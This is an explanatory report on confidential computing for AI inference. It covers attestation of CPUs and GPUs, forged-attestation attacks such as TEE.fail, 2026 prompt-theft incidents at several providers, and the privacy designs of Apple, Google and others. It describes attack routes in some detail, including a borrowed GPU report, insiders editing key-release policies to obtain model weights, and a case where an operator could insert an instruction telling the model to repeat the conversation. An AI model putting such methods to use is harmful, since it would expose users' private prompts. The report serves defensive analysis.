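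A draft on use cases for the IETF's attestation working group recommends keeping ordinary authentication alongside attestation, and binding the attestation to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gives the machine. The ordinary certificate stops an outsider who cannot obtain one for the service's domain, but not the provider, which controls the domain and can install the certificate on any machine.

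To protect itself against the provider, the client needs a list of acceptable chips. Both Intel's and AMD's attestations can identify the individual processor, but participants in the IETF discussions asked how a client would learn which identifiers are legitimate. If the provider writes the list, the provider can include a server in its own workshop. A neutral data-centre operator or an auditor would have to maintain the list, or the client would need separate proof of the machine's location.

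### Why the GPU depends on the CVM

The doctor's application sends the history to the CVM, which decrypts it and prepares the model's input for the GPU. If an ordinary virtual machine did this work, the host could read the history before it reached the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) therefore lists a CPU with SEV-SNP or TDX as a requirement for confidential mode on NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU.

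The GPU boots only firmware it has verified, then signs a report on its own state with certificates that lead back to NVIDIA instead of Intel or AMD. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the GPU releases the session keys for its link with the CVM only after the attestation checks succeed. *Confidential LLM Inference* adds that this encrypted link also authenticates commands and data, so the host cannot alter them without detection.

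Inside the GPU, access controls stop other software from accessing the prompt. Unlike Blackwell GPUs, the H100 does not encrypt its direct links to other GPUs, so several H100s working on one model must exchange data through the host to keep it protected.

The client has two attestations to check, one for the CVM and one for the GPU. The GPU's attestation shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is in confidential mode, but not that this GPU will process the client's prompt. The client relies on the measured code in the CVM to ensure that. This code should check the GPU, set up the encrypted link and send prompts nowhere else.

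### A GPU attestation from another computer

TEE.fail broke this arrangement without breaking a GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged a CVM attestation with the stolen Intel key and presented it together with the borrowed GPU attestation, so the unprotected language-model front end passed both checks. There was no honest CVM to check which GPU the front end used.

An attacker could presumably rent a suitable GPU, since Microsoft's and Google's clouds already offered H100s in confidential mode in 2025, and request a report from it whenever a client sent a challenge. The unprotected server could then process the prompt on any GPU, or save a copy and forward the prompt.

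A new nonce would not prevent this, because the attacker can pass it to the borrowed GPU. Including a hash of the GPU's report in the CVM's attestation would stop a host from presenting another GPU's report alongside a genuine CVM, but only while the Intel key is safe. An attacker who can forge the CVM's attestation can sign whatever hash matches the borrowed report. Having the GPU verify the CVM would also fail, because the GPU would accept an attestation signed with the stolen key.

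The client would need to know which GPUs belong to which processor to rule out a borrowed GPU even when an Intel key has leaked. A list of servers could record each processor's identifier with those of its GPUs. The client would then reject a key stolen from an unlisted processor, and a GPU that the list assigns to another server. The list would not stop an attacker who extracted the key from a listed processor and could obtain attestations from the GPUs in the same machine.

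Servers with several GPUs are harder to check. Even a client that recognised every GPU in a Blackwell server could not confirm how they are connected, because of the gap in attestation that *The Serialized Bridge* reported.

Researchers also know less about NVIDIA's design than about the CPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) was written to explain the system's inner workings as a foundation for later security research. Google had already published security reviews of AMD's security processor in 2022 and of Intel TDX in 2023. The shortage of published attacks on NVIDIA's attestation is therefore weak evidence that it is stronger than the CPUs' attestation. An attacker who can forge the CVM's attestation also does not need to break NVIDIA's.

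## How have confidential AI services been breached in practice?

Attackers have broken into confidential AI services through ordinary software flaws and bad settings. Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that run models inside TEEs, both reported breaches in November 2026. Phala's server was running in a mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, while NEAR AI's attacker exploited a flaw in software inside the TEE. In the same month, a researcher showed that Venice, which resells both companies' services, could have read answers that it promised to keep encrypted.

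### Two million prompts with bait in them

A study by HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, exposed the Phala breach (*Three breaches, endless leaks*, 2026). Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent widely used AI services two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are secrets planted as bait. The bait included passwords, web links, references to private code repositories, and keys to an empty account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

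*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each secret went into one prompt to one provider. Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it, so if somebody tried a key, the team could tell which prompt it came from. The method cannot detect someone who reads a prompt but doesn't use the secret in it, so the true number of leaks may be higher. A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence of theft than an attempt to use a key, because security software sometimes opens links automatically.

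Attackers had broken into at least three providers, and none of the three knew until the Dragos researchers told them. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the earliest break-in to mid-July. The largest case involved a couple of hundred AWS keys that the researchers had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The thief copied every request from those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before a model ran (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026). The thief was therefore probably copying traffic where it first arrived, not on the machines that ran the model.

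The thief tried some of the keys within hours, looked for stored files and passwords in the empty account, and tried to create new credentials to keep access. A single rented server used secrets from two of the providers, so one attacker appears to have been inside both at once. Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers processed those requests alongside the bait.

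In the other two cases, some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention (ZDR) flag. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many AI providers, defines ZDR as not routinely storing prompts or answers after processing, except for suspected child sexual abuse material. The flag restricts only the provider, so it does not stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive.

On one marketplace for AI inference, sellers collected customers' prompts without a break-in, by offering models at the lowest prices and switching on logging. The sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One seller in France tried passwords from two prompts and then several AWS keys. One of those keys had been sent to a different routing service, which forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers.

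A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. These included links from about two-thirds of the requests marked zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection". In another incident, somebody posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the team sent the prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so it concluded that whoever posted it had a saved copy of the whole prompt.

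The Chinese AI developer MiniMax has since explained some of the link visits. According to anoni.net's *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had saved links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, and had automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had disabled this on the affected routes and, apart from the link visits, had found no disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties. Dragos has not said whether the Feishu message also came from MiniMax. If it did, an employee could have found the link in a log of saved links without seeing the rest of the prompt.

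### What OpenRouter did

In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced on November 22 that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints, each one provider's service for one model, from ZDR eligibility. It removed some of the endpoints only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of those that leaked. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It notified customers who might be affected and began adapting Moore's method for continuous testing. It also linked to notices from three providers, including one from Together about prompts that leaked in June and July.

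By December 1, OpenRouter had still not named the providers it had dropped, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, but the names come from a post on X. Dragos did not name the three companies in which it found intruders either, so they may not be the same three.

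### Phala ran the server in bypass mode

Phala sells only TEE-based inference, but Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode.

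In principle, a client that checked the attestation could have noticed the problem. A server outside a TEE cannot produce a valid attestation of its own, and switching on a bypass inside a CVM should change the measurement if the measurement covers that setting.

Most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* notes, citing Dragos, that every company that forwards a prompt can read it in full. If the doctor's application from the earlier examples had used OpenRouter, OpenRouter could have read the patient's history before it reached Phala. The doctor would probably also have had to rely on OpenRouter to check Phala's attestation.

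Phala recorded 41.2 billion tokens from OpenRouter on October 26. By November 11, the daily figure in Phala's *Private Inference* had fallen to 648,000, and Miller found no traffic after that date. The traffic disappeared 11 days before OpenRouter's announcement, which suggests that at least one of the companies acted before the public knew about the problem.

Phala had also suffered another breach in June, which affected customers who ran their own software in its CVMs. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) explains that a flaw in its management interface allowed unauthorised changes to some CVMs. The attacker replaced a script that runs when a CVM starts, and the new script copied the customer's secrets to a server the attacker controlled. Only CVMs that used Phala's "offchain" key management system were vulnerable.

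Phala says the June breach did not affect the TEE or the attestation chain. That may be true of the hardware, but customers were still exposed because the attacker changed what the TEE ran. The attacker's script ran inside the TEE, where it could read the decrypted secrets.

### NEAR AI had a flaw inside the TEE

NEAR AI was using its TEE when an attacker broke in. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that the attacker ran code on one inference server through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program the company uses to run its models. Miller dates the attack to November 6 to 8 and identifies two mistakes by NEAR AI. The company had not set a password for SGLang's administrative functions, and a bug in its proxy, the program that passes requests to SGLang, let an outside request reach one of those functions.

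On November 8, the attacker could have observed requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. NEAR AI has not said that the attacker actually read any. The losses it confirmed were elsewhere:

- names and email addresses of about 100 users of Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already deprecated, with plan and balance information for some of them
- chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use a TEE
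- two customers' API keys, which were visible in logs.

The company found no sign that the attacker had accessed stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

The attacker reached these other systems from the inference server. A TEE does not stop malicious code inside it from using the server's network connections to attack the rest of the company.

The doctor's application could not have detected the break-in through attestation, because the attacker took over the software after it had started. The TEE hardware worked as its makers promise, but the service still could not guarantee that prompts stayed confidential. NEAR AI acknowledges this in its report and says it now examines the inference software as rigorously as the TEE.

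NEAR AI revoked the exposed credentials and installed a fix on all its inference servers. According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), NEAR AI had not identified the affected SGLang versions or said whether it had contacted the people whose requests went through the server that day. Those people may have included users of Leo, the AI assistant in the Brave browser, which runs some of its chats in NEAR AI's TEEs. NEAR AI has not said whether the server handled any Leo chats.

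### Venice could have swapped the reply key

Venice offers end-to-end encryption between its users and the TEEs of NEAR AI and Phala. Suppose the doctor's application uses this service. The application encrypts the patient's history with the TEE's public key, so Venice can't decrypt it. It also sends its own public key so that the TEE can encrypt the answer.

The application sent the reply key in an unencrypted part of the message that Venice's server rewrote on every request. A dishonest employee, or someone who had broken into the server, could have replaced the key with their own, and the TEE would then have encrypted the answer so that the attacker could read it. As with the relay attacks on attested TLS, every attestation check would still have passed. If the application had put the reply key inside the encrypted message, Venice could not have replaced it while leaving the patient's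 history intact.

A security researcher known as KTibow reported the flaw in November. KTibow also said that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction for the model to repeat the conversation so far, which would expose the doctor's questions as well as the answers. The flaw would have bypassed the TEE, but there is no public evidence that anyone exploited it.

NEAR AI designed the message format Venice used, and Phala kept it as a legacy option. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without finding the flaw. Miller wrote one of the reviews, and Juraj Bednar, who had built a program that encrypts Venice requests on the user's computer, wrote two.

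### What volunteer auditors found

Attestation did not stop the attacks on Phala and NEAR AI, but it gave outsiders evidence to examine. When a provider publishes its source code and settings, an auditor can match them to the measurement and learn what a server was running on a particular day. Miller explains that volunteers then look for gaps, such as ways the operator could change the software, or which systems that software can reach, without changing the attestation.

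This led to a warning at NEAR AI months before the breach. Teemoon, which makes an Android application for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every software image NEAR AI had published since July. In August, it pointed out that SGLang's control functions did not require a password. In September, it added that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those functions and outside requests.

Teemoon did not notice that one of the functions could run an attacker's code, or that the proxy had a bug. It later wrote that its audits "recorded the open door and missed both steps of the chain". But a password would probably have blocked the attack, so fixing the problem teemoon reported in August might have been enough to prevent it.

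An attacker could have read the same public files and noticed that the password was missing, though nobody has shown that the attacker at NEAR AI did so. Publishing settings helps users only if the provider acts on warnings before an attacker exploits the problem.

Few professionals check the smaller providers' software for flaws. Miller says the only professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice was a 2025 review of dstack by the security company zkSecurity. NEAR AI and Phala both build on dstack, the toolkit that the TEE.fail researchers attacked. Miller also knows of no private inference provider that pays people for reporting flaws in this software (a bug bounty). This lack of scrutiny may help explain why four reviews missed Venice's reply key.

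Some services reveal too little for an audit. Miller's earlier ratings, in *Is private inference real yet?*, put one service at Stage 0 because its attestation did not include enough information to check the code or the GPU. Tinfoil reached Stage 1 after the audit found that no setting the operator controlled could affect the path of a prompt. Venice's infrastructure was rated between Stage 0 and Stage 1, partly because its attestation was not always available.

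Outsiders can inspect much less at a provider without attestation. Working from outside, Moore needed five months and two million prompts to find intruders. The canary method does have the advantage of testing what happens to a prompt rather than what the provider's software is supposed to do, so it can catch a provider that has a sound TEE design but does not use it.

### Are providers with TEEs safer?

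The number of known cases is far too small to answer this. Miller observes that TEE providers are overrepresented among the three that OpenRouter dropped, assuming the post on X named them correctly. Together, TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. If OpenRouter had picked three providers at random, with each one's chance proportional to its traffic, the chance of picking at least one TEE provider would have been at most

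$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^3 \approx 1.5\%$$

But traffic is a poor basis for this comparison, because attackers don't necessarily choose companies by how many tokens they process. Suppose instead that one in ten of OpenRouter's providers used TEEs and that each provider was equally likely to be dropped. The same calculation would then give a 27% chance that at least one of the three companies used TEEs, which is not surprising. And if the three were a random sample of all providers with security problems, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of such providers that use TEEs would run from about 1% to 91%.

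The sample is not random either. Confidential services attract volunteer auditors and publish code for them to read, so outsiders may find a larger share of their flaws. Moore's results show that an intruder can stay inside an ordinary provider for months without anyone outside noticing. Phala belongs in a comparison of companies that sell TEE-based services, but it provides little evidence about whether a TEE helps when it is switched on.

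| Case | Role of the TEE | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Phala, June 2026 | Bypassed through a changed start-up script | Secrets in customers' CVMs |
| Phala, November 2026 | Not in proper use because of the bypass mode | Prompts |
| NEAR AI's inference server, November 2026 | In use, but the code inside had a flaw | Possibly confidential requests; account details from another system |
| Venice, November 2026 | Could be bypassed by replacing a key | Potentially answers and conversations; no known theft |
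| Inference marketplace, 2026 | None reported | Prompts that sellers logged |
| NEAR AI's older agents, November 2026 | Not in use | Chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents |

The last two NEAR AI cases in the table allow a small comparison between systems with and without a TEE. The attacker took data from the older agents, which ran without a TEE. NEAR AI has confirmed only that the attacker could have observed requests on the inference server, which used one.

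This does not show that the TEE limited the losses, because the attacker's code ran inside it and could have read the confidential requests. The older agents also had a stored chat history to steal, while the inference server may have held only the requests it was processing.

The details of Moore's largest case provide a better argument for TEEs. The thief copied requests as they arrived at the provider. If customers had encrypted those requests so that only a key inside a TEE could decrypt them, the thief would have copied ciphertext and needed a further flaw, like the one at NEAR AI, to read it. If buyers had required attestation that the marketplace sellers were running software that did not log prompts, the sellers could not simply have switched on logging. But a seller who kept the server at home could still have fitted an interposer.

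### Has anyone used a published hardware attack?

No public account of these incidents describes an attacker using an interposer, a side channel, a forged attestation or any other published attack on the TEE hardware. In the Phala and NEAR AI incidents, the attackers did not need one. After researchers disclosed TEE.fail in October 2025, Phala (2025) told customers that they remained fully protected because the attack required physical access to a running server. Seven months later, an attacker used a flaw in Phala's management interface to steal secrets from customers' CVMs.

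This is good evidence that outside attackers have found easier routes than the hardware. It is much weaker evidence about dishonest providers, which have no reason to report attacks on their own customers. A provider that read prompts with an interposer or a stolen attestation key could still show clients a valid attestation. Moore's canaries might expose such a provider if it used a planted secret, but they would not show how it got the prompt.

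## What must an attacker defeat in the large providers' systems?

To read a particular person's prompts in one of the largest confidential AI services, an attacker has to do more than break one TEE. Apple, Google and Meta also hide which user sent a request, so someone who controls a single server cannot easily direct a particular person's data to it. They publish records of the software they run and give their staff no ordinary way to log in. These barriers protect better against outsiders and individual employees than against the company that operates the whole system.

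### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in June 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. It runs on servers built around Apple's own chips, which Apple calls PCC nodes. The attestation covers all the code that runs on a node, so there is no untrusted host beside the protected software. The page-fault and cache attacks on Intel's and AMD's CVMs depend on a hostile hypervisor. On a PCC node, an attacker would first have to break into the attested software.

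Suppose the doctor asks an iPhone to summarise the patient's history, and the phone needs PCC to do it. According to Apple's technical overview, *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone receives a short list of nodes, checks their certificates and attestations, and encrypts the request so that only those nodes can decrypt it. The load balancers that distribute the traffic never have the key. One of the nodes runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request.

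Nodes are stateless, meaning they keep no user data after they answer. A node can write temporary data to a disk volume, but it picks new random encryption keys for that volume at every restart and does not save the old ones. It also periodically recycles the memory spaces where it handles requests. An intruder could read requests in progress but would find no archive of past ones. At NEAR AI, by contrast, the attacker found stored chat histories on the older agents.

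Apple's administrators cannot open a remote shell to run commands on a node. Nodes also have no debugging tools and no general-purpose log. Only metrics and log entries that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the node. A node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and it cannot load more code while running. This should rule out a developer bypass mode like the one on Phala's server.

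A flaw in the inference software, such as the one that let the attacker into NEAR AI's server, would still be dangerous. Apple tries to reduce this danger by initially processing incoming requests in separate address spaces and by writing the control software in Swift, a language that prevents many memory errors.

### A public record of each release

Apple could still sign a version of the software that copies prompts. To make this hard to hide, it records the measurement of every release in a transparency log, a public list from which no one can remove entries without detection. A phone encrypts its request only to nodes whose measurements match a release in the log.

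Transparency logs usually arrange their entries in a hash tree. The log hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs,

$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \parallel h_{\text{right}})$$

until a single root hash remains, which the log's operator signs. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the client recalculates the root. For a million entries this takes only 20 hashes, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. If the operator alters an old entry, the root no longer fits the earlier roots that other people have kept. An operator could try to show one root to a victim and another to everybody else, so outsiders also need to compare the roots they receive.

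The log does not stop Apple from releasing malicious software, but it leaves evidence of the release. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it or once relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. A malicious version could therefore run for weeks before outsiders had a copy to examine. Researchers then get all the compiled code but only some of the source code, which makes a well-hidden backdoor harder to find.

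Since October 2024, Apple has made the work easier by offering a research environment that runs the PCC software on a Mac. It also pays rewards for important findings, which Miller had not seen any of the smaller providers do.

### Why the attacker can't choose the victim

Apple's threat model, unlike Intel's and AMD's, includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access who might extract the data that a node is processing. Apple accepts that such an attacker might break a node, and tries to prevent them from using that node to target a specific person.

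The phone sends its request through a relay run by another company. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Apple and cannot decrypt the request. Apple still has to confirm that the request comes from a legitimate device, so the phone attaches a single-use credential based on a blind signature, which Apple creates without seeing what it signs.

In outline, Apple has a public RSA key, consisting of $N$ and $e$, and a private exponent $d$. The phone disguises its token $m$ with a random number $r$ and sends $m r^e$. Apple signs the disguised token:

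$$(m r^e)^d \equiv m^d r \pmod N$$

The phone divides by $r$ and is left with $m^d$, which is a valid signature on $m$. In a toy case with $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, a phone with $m = 5$ and $r = 2$ calculates $5 \times 2^3 = 40$ and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 7. Apple calculates $7^7$ and returns the remainder, 28. The phone divides by 2 to get 14. Anyone can check this signature by calculating $14^3$, which leaves a remainder of 5, the value of $m$. Apple saw only 7 and 28 when it signed, so when it later receives 5 and 14, it can confirm that the signature is valid but can't tell which phone asked for it.

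The load balancer then has to pick nodes without information that identifies the user. An attacker would have to control both the outside relay and Apple's load balancer to steer the doctor's requests by internet address. The phone also encrypts each request for only a subset of nodes, so a single compromised node can decrypt only a small share of the traffic. Apple says auditors can check the load balancer's choices statistically, which should reveal whether it favours a compromised node.

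If the patient's history happens to reach a broken node, the attacker can read it even though the sender is hidden, and the text may name both the patient and the doctor. A criminal who will accept anyone's medical records doesn't need to steer requests.

Apple also takes high-resolution images of a server's components before it seals the server and activates the tamper switch. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Phones require the server to have a certificate, which it gets only after these checks. The checks should catch an interposer fitted in transit, but they are less useful against someone who can defeat the tamper switch later.

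Users cannot repeat the inspections. In Apple's *SOC 3* (2025), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examines Apple's assertion that its controls over the PCC provisioning system were effective from July 2024 to July 2025. This is better evidence than Apple's word alone, but it concerns procedures and does not establish what is inside a particular server.

*OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that compares several confidential inference designs and proposes its own, objects that Apple both runs the service and controls the hardware root of trust. An attacker who corrupted Apple's certification process would not need to deceive a second company, and neither would Apple if it decided to certify a modified server.

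### Apple's move to Google's cloud

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and agents that use tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. PCC also continues to run on Apple's own chips, according to InfoQ (2026).

The new servers have a host beside the protected software, so attacks like TDXRay become relevant again. Apple says it does not rely only on confidential computing to stop them. It also treats the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the TCB, and applies its rules on publication and administrator access to both. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google built an open-source host stack for this purpose.

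If these checks work, the phone would reject a machine on which an attacker had installed a hypervisor that watches page faults. The attacker would need a flaw in the published host software instead. The drawback is a larger TCB, which means more code has to be free of such flaws.

Apple also added two protections against tampered-with or fake machines. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. An attacker who bought an Intel server and used the TEE.fail attack to extract its key at home should fail both checks, because the processor would not be in the ledger and the attacker would lack the second vendor's signature.

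Google is in a much better position to attack than that buyer because it owns the buildings and makes the Titan chip. The ledger identifies the machines in the fleet, but it would not necessarily show that someone had later fitted an interposer to one. But Apple decides which software its phones will trust, so Google cannot openly substitute its own version, and Apple cannot open a server without Google's help. Splitting control makes an attack by either company harder than an attack on a system it runs alone.

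Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate CVM that receives no outside input, which would have limited an attack like the one on NEAR AI. Someone who took over the inference software could read the requests passing through it, but should not be able to steal the keys and decrypt requests elsewhere. PCC frequently replaces the shared inference software, so an intruder would have to break in again.

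Apple said at launch that it would phase in the protections during a summer preview, so the earliest requests lacked some of them. In July, InfoQ reported that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved, and that Apple planned to update its security guide later in the year. The evidence for the ledger and the two roots of trust comes mostly from the companies' own descriptions.

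### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs a similar service, Private AI Compute, for Gemini features that handle sensitive data. Its technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), describes CVMs on AMD processors and a "hardened" platform for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google says this platform offers protection comparable to a typical TEE. The service also uses outside relays and anonymous tokens, deletes data after each session, and allows no shell access.

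Google commissioned the security company NCC Group to review Private AI Compute independently. After 100 person-days of work, the reviewers found strong protection against malicious insiders, but concluded that Google as a whole organisation could still expose user data (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*). These findings do not fully support Google's launch announcement, *Private AI Compute*, which promises that personal data is "not accessible to anyone else, not even Google".

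The reason is that, in the system they reviewed, Google checks its own attestations:

1. The phone's software contains a fixed public key for the service.
2. Keystore, an internal Google system, holds the matching private key. It decrypts data for a server only if the server has an authorisation token.
3. Borg Prime, which manages all the tasks on Google's network, issues the token after it checks the server's attestation.

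Google could make Borg Prime issue false tokens to a server that copies every prompt. The phone would not detect this, and only the hidden internet address would protect a particular user from targeting. A lone administrator would have much more difficulty doing this, because Google manages Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPU hardware under separate procedures meant to stop any one insider.

Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable, since whoever designs a chip could build in a hidden way to extract data. That is a good argument for why users have to trust the chip maker, but a weaker one for letting Google check the attestations. If phones compared the evidence with a public log themselves, Google would have to tamper with its hardware or leave a public trace, rather than just issue a false token.

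The review also left out the AMD platform and the phone apps, so it provides no evidence about attacks such as Fabricked. The reviewers found a timing weakness in the relay that might let an attacker identify a user under particular conditions. They rated it hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users hides the pattern. The reviewers also noted that the service did not pad messages to hide their length.

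The reviewers needed Google's cooperation for some checks. For example, they watched by screen share while Google crashed the programs on purpose, to confirm that crashes did not save user data to a file.

At launch, Google published only cryptographic digests of its server programs, which let outsiders tell that a program has changed but not what it does. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has since published an updated brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software, and the results of an independent audit. Users' devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. This should reduce users' dependence on Borg Prime, provided the devices check the hardware's evidence rather than just another statement from Google.

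The same announcement, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), introduced a plan for the service to remember users across sessions and devices. Google would store each person's context in an encrypted database and keep the keys only on that person's devices. When the assistant needs the context, the device connects to a TEE, which decrypts the data, processes the request, saves anything new and re-encrypts the database.

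Someone who stole the databases from storage would get only ciphertext. But an attacker inside the TEE could now get perhaps months of context from a single request, instead of one question. Personal databases also make it harder to keep requests anonymous. The service has to find the right database for each request, so unless it hides that lookup, an observer inside the system could link one person's requests to each other, even without knowing who the person was.

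In November, Google also introduced the TPU 8tx for confidential inference. The system pairs Google's AI chips with fifth-generation AMD EPYC processors, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Those EPYC processors use the Zen 5 design, on which all four of the ETH Zurich interconnect attacks worked, so customers would have to confirm that the machines have AMD's fixes.

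### Meta, Cohere and OpenAI

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features on WhatsApp messages in CVMs. Meta says it, too, uses anonymous credentials and a relay run by another company, and that a third party keeps a log of its software digests. These barriers depend on the phone being connected to the TEE it has checked. In the relay attack on the original version of Private Processing, the phone was not connected to that TEE, and the attacker did not need to compromise the hardware or the log.

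Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells confidential inference to businesses through Model Vault. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can access customers' data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). It plans to release the full serving software so that auditors can confirm the software does not log or leak data. Until then, customers have to trust Cohere for much of this.

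Model Vault is single-tenant, meaning customers do not share a deployment. This should prevent one customer from learning about another's prompts through a shared cache. It also means the operator knows whose data each deployment holds. Untargetable routing therefore does not help, because an attacker who wants a particular company's prompts knows which machine to attack.

OpenAI has been testing its Private Inference service with customers since November 2026. Business customers of OpenAI or Cohere can write their own software to check attestations, but most phone users cannot.

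### An open design on ordinary hardware

OpenPcc, published in June 2026, is an attempt to provide PCC's protections on hardware that any company can buy. The prototype runs on an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100. Intel's attestation service checks the evidence from both chips and signs a single token, which the client verifies before it sends a prompt. The company running the AI service therefore does not vouch for its own hardware.

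The researchers ran Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on OpenPcc and on the same serving arrangement without confidential computing, using 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size. With OpenPcc, the median delay before the first token rose by 6.73%. The largest increase was 28.9%, for a single short prompt that gave the model little work to do. Once the answer had started, the median slowdown was 3.78%.

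Fetching a new attestation took about two seconds, but many requests can share one. With $n$ requests per attestation, the average cost per request in milliseconds is

$$\frac{2032}{n} + 1.53$$

Spread over 100 requests, this is about 22 milliseconds per request. That delay is too short to justify skipping attestation checks, at least for a model that fits on one GPU. The tests did not include larger models spread over several GPUs.

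The security of the prototype is less convincing. It has no relay to hide users' addresses, no reproducible system image and no transparency log, although the paper's comparison table gives OpenPcc full marks for anonymity and reproducible builds. The client also accepts processors that Intel rates "OutOfDate", so an operator could keep using firmware with a known flaw. The paper leaves side channels out of scope and assumes that a dishonest operator cannot obtain the secret keys behind the chip makers' signatures, but TEE.fail had already extracted such a key from an Intel processor.

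| | Chips | Building | Public code | Who checks the attestation | Stored after the answer | Response to physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's chips | Apple | Apple | All binaries, some source code | User's device | Nothing | Inspection, tamper switch, untargetable routing |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Google | All binaries promised; open-source host software | User's device | Nothing | Hardware ledger, two roots of trust, untargetable routing |
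| Private AI Compute | AMD and Google | Google | Digests at launch; fuller software record since September 2026 | Google's Borg Prime at launch; checks by users' devices announced | Nothing at launch; encrypted memory planned | Memory encryption, data-centre security, outside relays |
| Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA | Meta | Digests in a third-party log | WhatsApp app | Nothing, according to Meta | Memory encryption, data-centre security, outside relay |
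| OpenPcc prototype | Intel and NVIDIA | Any operator | Open-source prototype | User's client, through Intel's service | Nothing | Left to the chip makers |

### Keeping a model's weights from the cloud host

Confidential inference can also protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, from the company that hosts it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this as a separate goal from keeping prompts private, and a system can achieve one without the other. An AI company could truthfully say that it uses confidential computing even if the TEE only protects its model from the cloud host and the company can still read every prompt.

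To protect prompts, the user's device checks the attestation before it sends data. To protect weights, a key service run for the model's owner performs the check before it releases a decryption key. The owner first encrypts the weights $W$ with a data key $D$, then encrypts $D$ with a master key $K$ that stays inside the key service. The cloud host stores only

$$E_D(W) \quad \text{and} \quad E_K(D)$$

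When a server needs the model, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The TEE copies in the encrypted weights and creates a temporary key pair.
2. It sends the key service $E_K(D)$ and an attestation that contains the temporary public key.
3. The key service checks the attestation, including whether the measurement belongs to approved software.
4. It decrypts $D$, encrypts it again to the temporary public key and sends it back.
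5. The TEE recovers $D$ and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

An ordinary server, or a TEE with altered software, gets nothing at step 4. But an attacker who can forge an attestation that the key service accepts needs only one request to obtain the key to the whole model, whereas prompts would leak only as users sent them.

Several insiders can get around the exchange without attacking the hardware. Anyone who can edit the key service's access policy can add a rule that releases the key to themselves. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, someone who steals an administrator account on Amazon's cloud could find the encrypted weights in storage, change the policy and decrypt them. If the key service belongs to the cloud host, the host's staff may also be able to bypass the policy.

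The owner can run the key service on its own machines instead. This keeps the keys from the cloud host, but the owner must then protect the service and check attestations correctly. A third option is to run the key service inside a TEE, so that the keys never leave protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND, a US research organisation, effectively requires this for models that need its top two security levels, which cover theft by states. RAND also calls for TEEs that resist physical attacks, but current server chips from Intel and AMD do not protect against interposers.

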